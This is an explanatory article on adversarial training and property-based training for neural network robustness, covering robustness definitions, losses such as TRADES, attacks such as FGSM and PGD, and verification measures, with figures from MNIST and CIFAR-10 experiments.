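# Adversarial training for neural network robustness, and its relation to property-based training

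## What robustness means and how adversarial training began

Adversarial training trains a neural network to be robust, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Each training step searches for the small change that 
most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed input. Property-based training generalises this method. An engineer writes a requirement in logic, and a set of rules translates it into a number that grows with the size of the violation. The network then trains on inputs that violate the requirement. Both methods go back to the discovery in 2013 that networks that classify ordinary test images almost perfectly fail on altered copies that a person can hardly tell from the originals.

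### Networks, losses and distances

A neural network here is a function f that takes a vector of numbers and returns a vector of scores. In MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits used in most of the early experiments, the input has 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in a 28 × 28 image, and the output has ten scores, one for each digit. The digit with the highest score is the network's answer. How f behaves depends on its parameters θ, the many thousands of numbers adjusted during training.

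Raw scores can have any size, so a classifier usually ends with the softmax function, which turns scores z into probabilities:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

The results are positive, add up to one and keep the order of the scores. Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss. This is usually cross-entropy, which for an image with a single correct class is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. Gradient descent lowers the loss in steps. At each step, the computer calculates how the loss responds to a slight change in each parameter, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces it. With the parameters θ fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x shows how to alter the image so that the loss rises,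 and most attacks on a network start from this gradient.

To define a "small change" to an image, we need a way to measure distance. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change in any pixel. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The two distances can rank the same changes differently. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 and an ℓ2 distance of 2.8. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on both measures, which is larger than the first change in ℓ∞ but smaller in ℓ2.

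The ε-ball around an image x̂ is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. Under ℓ∞ it is a box in which every pixel may move up or down by ε on its own. A robustness property can then take this form:

for all x, if |x − x̂| ≤ ε, then f gives x the correct class of x̂

An input in the ball that breaks the rule is an adversarial example. Other versions of the property limit how much the scores may change, without constraining the class.

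### Why examples are not enough

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over a finite list of images. The property above covers every point in a region, and for MNIST the ℓ∞ box around a single image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, a number with 237 digits. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues conclude that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the "for all" includes vectors outside the data set. Two networks can give the same outputs on every training image, and so have the same ordinary loss, yet give different outputs at a point very close to one of those images.

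Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that fits the data and also resists small changes to its input. Standard training does not specify that the function should resist these changes, so the training procedure has to be changed to include that requirement.

Adding random points from each ball to the training data, labelled like the image at the centre, helps much less than one would expect. The reason became clear from the first studies of adversarial examples.

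### From adversarial examples to the min–max objective

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They tested the assumption that a network which generalises well will behave sensibly on images very close to its training images. For each image x, they looked for the smallest change r, in ℓ2 distance, that makes the network assign x + r to a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate optimiser, which succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied. AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich".

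Random noise did much less harm. On MNIST, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits hard for a person to read, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image seldom hits. Many of the same altered images also fooled networks with a different number of layers, or networks trained on a separate half of the data, so the pockets were not an accident of one training run.

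The same group made the first attempt at training on such inputs. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and continually replaced part of the pool with new ones. A small MNIST network trained this way reached a test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% with weight decay alone (a penalty on large parameters) and about 1.3% with dropout (switching off random units during training). These errors were measured on ordinary test images, so they show slightly better generalisation but not how well the network withstood new attacks. The improvement appeared only when the group perturbed the outputs of the inner layers as well as the images, and each example required a computationally intensive optimisation.

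A year later Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, and they offered a method that needed less computation. In a purely linear score w·x, where w is a vector of weights, changing the input by η moves the score by w·η. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the most damaging change moves each one by exactly ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the score moves by ε·m·n, so the damage grows with the number of pixels while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. For example, with 784 pixels, weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the score shifts by 3.9. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of their effects cancel and the typical shift is about 0.14.

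The argument leads to an attack that needs only one gradient computation and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made a maxout network (a type built from piecewise linear units) misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on freshly attacked images, and the error under attack fell to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on images with random noise instead. The error under attack was 86.2% when the noise moved each pixel by plus or minus ε, and 90.4% when it moved each pixel by a random amount within that range.

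This is evidence that the search matters and that exposure to altered images alone does little. However, the 17.9% figure measures resistance to the attack used in training, and is little evidence of resistance to a stronger one. Even against the training attack, the network gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 81.4%.

Later evidence has weakened the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. The explanation assumes that an image and its adversarial copy lie more or less within one such region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from one to the other crosses many regions, and that attack directions tend to cross more of them than random directions do. Adversarial training does not depend on the linear explanation, because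 it needs only a search that finds harmful inputs.

What the early work lacked was a statement of the goal that did not refer to a particular attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, supplied one in the form that the field still uses:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct class, L is the loss, S is the set of allowed changes (for instance, all δ with ℓ∞ size at most ε), and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation searches for the allowed change that gives the current network the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce this highest loss, averaged over the data. Mądry and colleagues trace the min–max idea to the statistician Abraham Wald's work from 1939 onwards, and two papers from 2015 had already applied it to neural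 networks, using one-step attacks.

Their contribution was to search thoroughly for the inner maximum. In each training step, the procedure draws a batch of images, moves each one to a random point in its ball, and runs projected gradient descent (PGD): several small steps that raise the loss, each followed by a move back into the ball if needed. The procedure then updates the parameters with an ordinary gradient step, using the loss at the points where the searches ended. The justification for using those points is a theorem by Danskin, which shows that, for a smooth loss, the gradient at the true inner maximum gives a direction in which the min–max objective falls. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because the loss of a real network has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

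On MNIST with ε = 0.3, an ordinarily trained network classified 99.2% of clean images correctly and 6.4% after a one-step attack. The PGD-trained network scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, was harder. With changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the PGD-trained network scored 87.3% on clean images, compared with 95.2% for an ordinarily trained network, and 45.8% under attack.

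These figures don't guarantee robustness. If the objective's true inner maximum were small for an image, no allowed change could fool the network there, but PGD finds only the highest loss it reaches, which may be below the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues found similar loss values from a great many random starting points and took this as a sign that much worse points are hard to find with gradients. They conceded that isolated ones could exist.

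### Requirements written in logic

Meanwhile, other researchers were studying how to make a network's outputs satisfy background knowledge that no single label expresses. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) starts from constraints on the outputs, such as "exactly one class is true". It treats each output as the probability that a corresponding variable is true, independently of the others, and calculates the probability that the constraint holds. The semantic loss is proportional to the negative logarithm of that probability. For three classes, outputs of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 satisfy "exactly one" with probability 0.75, whereas three outputs of 0.5 satisfy it with probability 0.38 and so have a higher loss.

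Training adds a weighted version of this term to the usual loss. Because the constraint does not mention the correct class, the term can also be computed on unlabelled images. With only 100 labelled MNIST digits, it raised a network's test accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. But the constraint cannot express robustness, because it applies only to the network's outputs on the images supplied, with no ball around each image and no search for violations.

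*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019), a system from ETH Zurich, combined the two lines of work. Its constraints can compare any quantities computed from inputs, neurons and outputs, and can be required to hold at every point in a region. DL2 translates each constraint into a loss that is zero exactly when the constraint holds. During training, an adversary looks for a point in the region that violates the constraint, and an optimiser changes the network's parameters so that the constraint holds at that point.

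This is the min–max scheme with a logical requirement in place of the classification loss, so Fischer and colleagues describe adversarial training as enforcing one specific constraint. Another of their constraints requires a classifier of everyday images to keep the combined probability of the "people" classes (baby, boy, woman and so on) close to 0 or close to 1. A third limits how fast the outputs may change between any two points near two training images.

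Writing requirements as formulas makes it possible to compare training methods by the formula each one trains a network to satisfy. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) did this for the main families of robust training in a case study, *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, and found that the families train networks to satisfy different properties, all called "robustness". Sets of rules that turn formulas into losses are called differentiable logics. Several competing ones exist, and Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, proposed a common language for defining and comparing them. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow et al. (2025) combined such logics with box-shaped input regions, recovered well-known properties as special cases, and tested the framework on MNIST and on a network that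 controls a glider drone.

### Training, verifying and retraining

A logical formula can also be given to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a finished network has a given property. The results for networks trained in the ordinary way are discouraging. *Property-Driven Training*, a tutorial for the specification language Vehicle, reports results for a very small network on 500 images of clothing. The verifier proved robustness for 82.6% of the images at the smallest of four values of ε, but for only 29.8%, 3.8% and 0% as ε grew. Casadio and colleagues tested accurate baseline networks, and their verifier could prove robustness for at most 1.5% of images.

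When a proof about conventional software fails, the programmer looks for the bug. This doesn't work for a neural network, because nobody can tell which of its parameters matter, and even a modest MNIST network has 101,770 of them. In *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning*, Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz (2020) point out that many different networks fit the same data about equally well, and that engineers rarely care which one they get. If they can't verify one, they are free to verify and deploy another.

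Continuous verification is a cycle. The engineer states the property, trains a network and runs the verifier. If the proof fails, the engineer retrains with the property built into the loss or with adversarial training, and may also shrink the network or simplify its non-linear parts to make the proof easier. The engineer then runs the verifier again. New data can restart the cycle.

The cycle works as intended only if the training loss expresses the same property that the verifier checks. Cordeiro and colleagues warn that current tools do not ensure this, and that mismatches have turned up even for simple robustness properties.

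### Three claims to keep apart

People who call a network robust may mean any of three things. The weakest is that a search found no violation. The strength of this evidence depends on the search method. Random sampling is a poor method in high dimensions. In experiments by Casadio and colleagues, more than 98% of sampled points satisfied the property, a figure they call deceptive. PGD is far better at finding violations, but one may still exist for an image where PGD finds none.

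A stronger claim is that no violation exists in a stated region. Only a proof can support this claim, because the region contains more points than any search could visit. The proof holds for the chosen distance, the chosen ε and the particular images at the centres of the balls, and does not cover inputs outside those balls. If a verifier runs out of time, it remains unknown whether the region contains a violation.

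The claim that matters to users, that the network is safe in use, does not follow from the other two. The inputs a network will meet have no precise mathematical definition, so specifications usually cover only small balls around known data. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a robustness guarantee may depend on a threat model, which specifies what an attacker can change, and that natural shifts in the data do not imply this model. For example, fog over a road sign may change every pixel by much more than ε.

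Cordeiro and colleagues add that verifiers check a translated copy of the network, which often uses exact real numbers where the running program rounds, and that the network is usually one component of a larger system. Their example is a controller that advises an aircraft on how to avoid a collision. One property requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this property assumes that the network receives the other aircraft's correct position and speed, but a faulty sensor can get both wrong.

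## Writing down the robustness property and deciding how to measure it

A robustness property covers the inputs in an ε-ball around a data point, and it must also specify what the network's output must do on those inputs. Researchers have defined this output requirement in at least four ways. The choice matters for training and for proof because a network can have one of these properties and lack another.

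### Four definitions

Let x̂ be a data point with true class y, and let f(x) be the network's output on an input x. Casadio and colleagues compare four properties. Each begins "for all x with |x − x̂| ≤ ε", and they differ in the condition that follows:

- Classification robustness: arg max f(x) = y, meaning that the true class has the highest score.
- Strong classification robustness: f(x)ᵧ ≥ η, meaning that the true class has a probability of at least η.
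- Standard robustness: ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ, meaning that the output moves by at most δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L·|x − x̂|, meaning that the output moves by at most L times as much as the input.

Classification robustness fails wherever the network misclassifies x̂, because the ball around x̂ includes x̂ itself. Standard and Lipschitz robustness do not depend on the true class, so even a useless network that gives the same output for every input satisfies both, with δ = 0 and L = 0.

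Some researchers also define classification robustness without the true class. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) requires only that the network give x the same class as x̂, whether or not that class is correct. A network that labels a 7 as a 9 throughout the ball then counts as robust. For an imperfect network, the share of robust points can therefore be higher under this definition than under the one that uses the true class, and it is never lower.

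Strong classification robustness began as a workaround for the arg max function, which jumps from one class to another and so has no slope for gradient descent to follow. In DL2, Fischer and colleagues instead used a threshold of 0.52 on the true-class probability. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) expresses classification robustness more directly, as a series of comparisons in which the true class must score at least as high as class 0, class 1, and so on. A differentiable logic can turn each comparison into a loss.

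### Which property implies which

Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because no input in the ball is further than ε from x̂. For example, with L = 2 and ε = 0.1, the output can move by at most 0.2. The converse does not hold. If the output moves by 0.2 when the input moves by 0.001, the network may still satisfy standard robustness with δ = 0.2, but Lipschitz robustness would require L to be at least 200.

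Casadio and colleagues point out that some functions satisfy standard robustness but not Lipschitz robustness for any L, because x can be arbitrarily close to x̂. This applies to functions that jump. Flinkow et al. note that networks built from ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged) always have some finite L. That L may be far too large to be useful.

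Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness when η is above 0.5. If the true class has more than half of the probability, no other class can match it. At η = 0.4 the implication fails, because the true class could have a probability of 0.42 and another class 0.45.

This argument requires a final softmax. Casadio and colleagues assume one in their theory, but their experiments use raw scores limited to between −100 and 100, because their verifier, Marabou, cannot handle softmax. On raw scores, the true class can pass a threshold of 0.52 with a score of 0.6 while another class scores 3. Flinkow and colleagues make this point and call classification robustness the stronger property. Strictly, neither property implies the other on raw scores, since the true class can also have the highest score while falling below the threshold.

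Neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other, even when the network's outputs are probabilities. Casadio and colleagues show this with an ambiguous handwritten digit that a network labels 7 with 51% probability. Suppose a small change to the image raises this probability to 91%. The class stays the same, so classification robustness holds, but the output has moved by 0.4, which violates standard robustness for any δ below 0.4. Now suppose the change instead lowers the probability from 51% to 49% and the answer becomes 9. Classification robustness fails, but the output has moved by only 0.02, which standard robustness allows for any δ of at least 0.02.

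Casadio and colleagues think standard robustness gives the right result in both cases, because a little noise should not make a network highly confident, and an uncertain answer may reasonably flip. This argument is good if people use the probabilities. But if a machine acts only on the class, the jump to 91% has no effect on what it does, while the flip from 7 to 9 changes its action.

A limit on how far the outputs can move also guarantees that the predicted class stays the same if the margin at x̂, the gap between the two highest outputs, is large enough. If no output moves by more than δ, the margin shrinks by at most 2δ, so the class cannot change when the margin is above 2δ. For example, probabilities of 0.85 and 0.10 leave a margin of 0.75, so any δ below 0.375 is enough. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, δ would have to be below 0.01.

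Combining the margin with a Lipschitz constant L gives a safe distance. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives this distance for ℓ∞ as the margin divided by 2L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks built around this idea, calls such a distance a certificate. A program can compute it for each input without running a separate verifier.

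### The property behind the adversarial loss

The loss used in adversarial training suggests that the method optimises a property other than standard robustness. Casadio and colleagues, however, identify standard robustness as the property it optimises, and the Vehicle tutorial repeats this and treats it as the method's main limitation.

Suppose that the worst cross-entropy loss in the ball around x̂ is at most c. The loss at x is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the network gives to the true class. For every x in the ball, then,

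−log p(x) ≤ c, and so p(x) ≥ e^(−c)

This is strong classification robustness with η = e^(−c). The implication also holds in reverse, so the two statements are equivalent. For example, a worst-case loss of 0.1 means the true class has probability at least 0.905 everywhere in the ball.

If c is below log 2, about 0.693, the true class has more than half of the probability throughout, so the network's answer is always correct. If the worst loss on a ten-class problem is above log 10, about 2.30, the true class's probability falls below 0.1 somewhere, and another class must be more probable there. Between 0.693 and 2.30, the loss alone does not determine whether the network's answer is correct.

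Limiting the worst-case cross-entropy loss does give some standard robustness. If the loss never exceeds c, the true class always has a probability of at least e^(−c). The other classes then share at most 1 − e^(−c), so no probability can move by more than that amount. A worst-case loss of 0.1 therefore gives standard robustness with δ ≈ 0.095.

A network can have perfect standard robustness and still have a high adversarial loss. If it gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 on every input, its output never changes and its loss is always 2.30. A low adversarial loss limits how much the softmax probabilities can vary within the ball, but not how much the raw scores can. Adding 100 to all ten scores leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, so the scores may still vary widely. A network trained with softmax may therefore fail when standard robustness is verified on its raw scores.

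To train for standard robustness, the loss has to compare the output on the changed input with the output on the original. TRADES, the method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, comes close to this. They split the robust error, the share of inputs with a wrong answer somewhere in their ball, into two parts. The natural error counts inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any change. The boundary error counts inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer flips. TRADES has one loss term for each part. For many classes, in the notation of *SORA* (2026), it minimises the average of

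L(f(x̂), y) + (1/λ) · max over x in the ball of KL(f(x̂) ‖ f(x))

L is the ordinary cross-entropy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the distributions p and q are the same and grows as they move apart. The usual weight 1/λ for CIFAR-10 is 6. If the largest divergence in the ball is k, Pinsker's inequality shows that no class probability moves by more than √(k/2). A divergence of at most 0.02 therefore gives standard robustness with δ = 0.1.

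The next table shows both losses for four changes in the true-class probability. Two of the changes come from Casadio and colleagues' example of a clear digit, where that probability starts at 85%. In each case, a single other class is assumed to have the rest of the probability.

| True-class probability | Classification robustness | Standard robustness, δ = 0.1 | Cross-entropy after the change | KL divergence |
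|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% → 83% | holds | holds | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| 85% → 45% | fails | fails | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 51% → 91% | holds | fails | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| 51% → 49% | fails | holds | 0.71 | 0.0008 |

Cross-entropy is high in exactly the rows where classification robustness fails, and the divergence is high in exactly the rows where standard robustness fails. A search that maximises cross-entropy would choose the change from 51% to 49% over the jump to 91%, while a search that maximises the divergence would choose the jump. The full TRADES loss also includes the true class, through its first term. For standard robustness alone, Flinkow et al. use DL2's rules to derive the loss max{0, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − δ} from the formula.

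The target of adversarial training suits engineers who want to prove classification robustness, which is the focus of most verification work according to Flinkow et al. Engineers who need stable outputs should train on a loss that measures how far the output moves.

The bound e^(−c) applies to a single data point, but training lowers an average over many points. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, worked out what a low average guarantees. Every point with a wrong answer somewhere in its ball has a worst loss of at least 0.693, so the share of such points is at most the average worst loss divided by 0.693. An average of 0.2 therefore allows up to 29% of points to have a wrong answer nearby. The limit is much tighter for confident errors. For wrong answers with at least 90% confidence, the divisor rises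 to 2.30 and the limit falls to 9%. All these bounds require the true maximum loss in each ball, which PGD may not find.

### Choosing ε and the distance

A large ε is desirable because it makes new inputs more likely to fall inside a ball that the engineer has verified, as the Vehicle tutorial explains. Ideally the property would hold around every possible input, which researchers call global robustness. But according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), global robustness verifiers are limited to smaller networks than local verifiers. Engineers therefore check the balls around a sample of inputs, which at least lets them compare networks.

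Most work on proving robustness uses the ℓ∞ distance. A proof for one distance carries over only partly to another. On a 784-pixel image, a proof for the ℓ∞ box of radius ε also covers the ℓ2 ball of radius ε, which lies inside the box. A proof for an ℓ2 ball of radius r covers an ℓ∞ box only up to radius r/28, where the box's corners touch the edge of the ball. Part of the box may lie outside the legal range of pixel values, so Flinkow et al. restrict the property to valid images.

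When inputs are physical measurements, the same ε can cover a much larger share of one input's range than of another's. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) trained a controller whose inputs include a pitch angle between −0.93 and −0.07 radians and a horizontal position between 0.48 and 41.7 metres. An ε of 0.1 would cover 12% of the angle's range in each direction, but only 0.2% of the position's, so they rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1 before adversarial training. Another solution is to replace the ε-ball with a hyper-rectangle, a box with separate lower and upper limits for each input.

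A ball may also contain no valid input other than the one at its center. This doesn't happen with images, since every point near an image is another image, but Flinkow et al. point out that it can happen with the numerical representation of a sentence.

Standard and Lipschitz robustness each need a second number, δ and L respectively, which is harder to choose than the first. People can interpret δ as the largest acceptable change in a probability. Casadio and colleagues regard Lipschitz robustness as the most desirable of the four properties but also the hardest to interpret, because L relates two distances that have no natural relationship. For instance, it is unclear why a probability should change by at most twice the pixel distance rather than three times.

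### When the ball crosses a class boundary

If ε is too large, the ball around an image of one class may include images that really belong to another, and classification robustness then requires the network to misclassify them. The clearest case is two data points with different labels less than 2ε apart. Their balls overlap, and the property requires two different classes for every input in the overlap. For the property to hold at every data point, ε can therefore be at most half the distance between the closest pair of differently labelled points.

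Such conflicts put a lower bound on the adversarial loss. Suppose that two equally common points with different classes have overlapping balls. At a shared input, the network gives probability p to one class and at most 1 − p to the other. The average of the two losses is lowest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.693, so training cannot reduce the average worst loss for the pair below that value. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) extends this reasoning to whole data sets. It links the data points that can conflict and solves a convex optimisation problem to find the lowest worst-case loss that any classifier could achieve. An engineer can use this bound to find values of ε at which robust classification is impossible, and to tell whether a high loss comes from poor training or from a requirement that no classifier could meet. On benchmark data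 sets, the best robust training methods still had losses above the bound, so conflicts between data points do not explain all of the remaining loss.

Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which a useless classifier scores better than a perfect one under the definition. Inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates between strips of width ε. A perfect classifier makes no ordinary errors, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within ε of a strip of the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an ordinary error and a robust error of 50%.

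Standard robustness is easier to satisfy here. A classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 0.55 on every strip makes no ordinary errors, and its probabilities never differ by more than 0.1, but its predictions are never confident. Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding both forms of classification robustness where possible, because both make sense only if the data points lie away from the true boundaries. They think this assumption usually holds, since most data sets give each input a single label. That is weak evidence, because people also give a single label to an ambiguous digit.

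Reducing ε is the simplest remedy, but it also shrinks the region that the property covers. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2021) instead limits the search to changed inputs that still belong to the original class. Deciding which inputs qualify would require an oracle that knows the true class of every input, so training has to approximate one. Cordeiro and colleagues describe confidence-based robustness, which allows changes of class for inputs close to the network's decision boundary, such as the flip from 51% to 49%. This property is harder to specify and verify.

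### Three measures

Casadio and colleagues define three common measures of how far a network satisfies the chosen property. Constraint accuracy is the share of inputs drawn at random from the balls that satisfy the property. Constraint security is the share of test points for which an attack, usually PGD, finds no violation. Verified satisfaction is the share of test points for which a verifier proves that the ball contains no violation. The names vary between papers, and Fischer and colleagues use "constraint accuracy" to mean constraint security.

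The goal is to measure the share of test points whose balls contain no violation. Constraint accuracy and constraint security can be higher than this share but never lower, because neither random draws nor an attack can find a violation where none exists. Verified satisfaction can be lower than this share, because the verifier may run out of time on a ball with no violations, but it cannot be higher if the verifier is correct.

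No such order holds between constraint accuracy and constraint security, because random draws sometimes hit a violation that an attack misses. Constraint accuracy also counts random draws, whereas constraint security counts test points. If 1% of the volume of every ball violates the property, constraint accuracy is about 99% even though no test point satisfies the property.

A network's constraint accuracy can be far higher than its constraint security. When Flinkow et al. tested an ordinarily trained MNIST network for standard robustness with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, its constraint accuracy was 85.64% and its constraint security was 0.49%.

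Testing a property with an attack can be just as misleading as testing it with random samples. Flinkow and colleagues trained MNIST networks for classification robustness at ε = 0.2 with a loss from Gödel logic, in which the truth of "A and B" is the lower of the two truth values. Averaged over five training runs, constraint accuracy was 95.3%, and constraint security was 94.7% when the attack maximised the same Gödel loss. When the attack used a loss from the group's own logic, constraint security on the same networks fell to 0.3%. The verifier proved the property for none of the test points it checked and left only 0.4% undecided, so nearly all of them had violations. The first attack probably missed these violations because the gradient of the Gödel loss vanishes once an input satisfies the property, leaving PGD no direction to follow. A constraint security figure therefore means little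 unless researchers also state the attack and the loss it maximised.

Undecided cases also make the measurement less precise. For networks that the same group trained with its own logic, the verifier proved the property for 46.0% of the points it checked and left 30.0% undecided, with a limit of 30 seconds per point. The true share for those points therefore lies between 46% and 76%. On the full test set, the attack found no violation for 67.7% of points, which suggests the upper part of this range is too high.

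A network with constant output scores 100% on all three measures for standard robustness, so none of them shows whether a network is useful. Flinkow et al. therefore also report ordinary accuracy, and rank networks by the product of accuracy, constraint accuracy and constraint security.

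## Finding the worst input within the allowed region

Attacking a network and training it to be robust both require searching the allowed region for the input with the highest loss, a problem called the inner maximisation. If the search misses violations, an attack overstates the network's robustness and training uses the wrong inputs. An exact solution is usually infeasible for a deep network because the loss can have many separate peaks. For a linear score, the solution can be derived in one line of algebra, and the standard attacks were developed from that case.

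### The linear case

Suppose a classifier computes a score w·x + b, and a positive score means the correct class. As in the linear explanation of adversarial examples, the most damaging change under ℓ∞ moves every input by ε against the sign of its weight. Input i then lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, the most that it can, so the lowest score in the ball is exactly

w·x + b − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

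With weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the worst drop is 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. An input with a score of 0.3 has an adversarial example, and an input with a score of 0.4 provably has none. (Under ℓ2 the worst drop is ε times the length of w, which here is 0.23.)

The same formula solves the inner maximisation for logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−s)), where s is the score in favour of the correct class. The loss rises as s falls, so the input with the lowest score has the highest loss. Adversarial training therefore minimises the loss with s replaced by s − εΣ|wᵢ|, without a search. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied the attack with ε = 0.25 to a logistic regression model that distinguishes 3s from 7s, the model's error rose from 1.6% to 99%.

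They also compared this loss with a common penalty on large weights, which adds the same multiple of Σ|wᵢ| to the loss however large the scores are. In adversarial training the sum is inside the logarithm, so its effect fades once the classifier is confident. If εΣ|wᵢ| = 1, the attack raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69 for an input with s = 1, but only from 0.002 to 0.007 for an input with s = 6.

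### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A network's loss is not linear in its input, but close to a data point x̂ it is approximately so:

L(x̂ + δ) ≈ L(x̂) + g·δ

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, computed at x̂. The attacker wants to raise this expression, so the best change under the approximation is δ = ε·sign(g), with a predicted rise of εΣ|gᵢ|. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-gradient attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used in their experiments:

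x = x̂ + ε·sign(g)

FGSM moves straight to a corner of the ball, on the assumption that the gradient at the centre holds all the way there. Mądry and colleagues found that for small ε, FGSM often finds points close to those that a longer search finds. At larger ε, the gradient can change direction on the way. With changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, their ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network classified 32.7% of images correctly after FGSM, but only 3.5% after 20 steps of PGD.

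### Many steps: projected gradient descent

PGD takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Despite its name it climbs the loss, which amounts to descending on the loss with its sign reversed. For an ℓ∞ ball, the procedure is:

1. Choose a random starting point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by a fixed amount α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
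4. Project the result: move any coordinate that has left the ball back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Restart from other random points, and keep the point with the highest loss.

Each pass through steps 2 to 4 is a small FGSM attack. Taking the sign discards the size of the gradient, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by α, which makes α easier to choose. A coordinate with zero gradient does not move.

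Projection is simple for images. If a pixel has brightness 0.9 and ε = 0.3, the ball allows 0.6 to 1.2 and the legal range ends at 1, so the search keeps the pixel between 0.6 and 1. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that under ℓ∞, applying the two limits one after the other, in either order, always gives the nearest allowed image. Under ℓ2, this gives an allowed image, but not always the nearest one.

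The procedure works when ε differs between coordinates. Flinkow et al.'s framework for property-based training stores a lower and an upper limit for each input and clips to those limits, so the same search covers any hyper-rectangle.

### Step size, number of steps and restarts

After K steps of size α, a coordinate has moved by at most Kα. Ten steps of 0.01 move it at most 0.1, so PGD starting from the centre of a ball with ε = 0.3 cannot reach the edge. PGD can then be weaker than FGSM, which reaches the edge in one step. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports this reversal for cybersecurity classifiers that work on tables of measurements, where PGD overtook FGSM only when the step size was raised to about 0.05. The paper recommends α = ε/K for such data, which reaches the edge only if every step goes the same way. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) allows more movement, with 20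 steps of 0.25ε that add up to 5ε, more than twice the width of the ball.

If the step size α is at least 2ε, a single step moves a coordinate from anywhere in its range to one end. The search then jumps between corners and cannot settle on a peak elsewhere.

More steps and more restarts both strengthen the attack, at a cost. Mądry and colleagues attacked their PGD-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3 with increasing effort:

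| Attack | Gradients computed per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The network is the same in every row, so an evaluation that stopped at 40 steps would have overstated its robustness by at least 3.9 percentage points.

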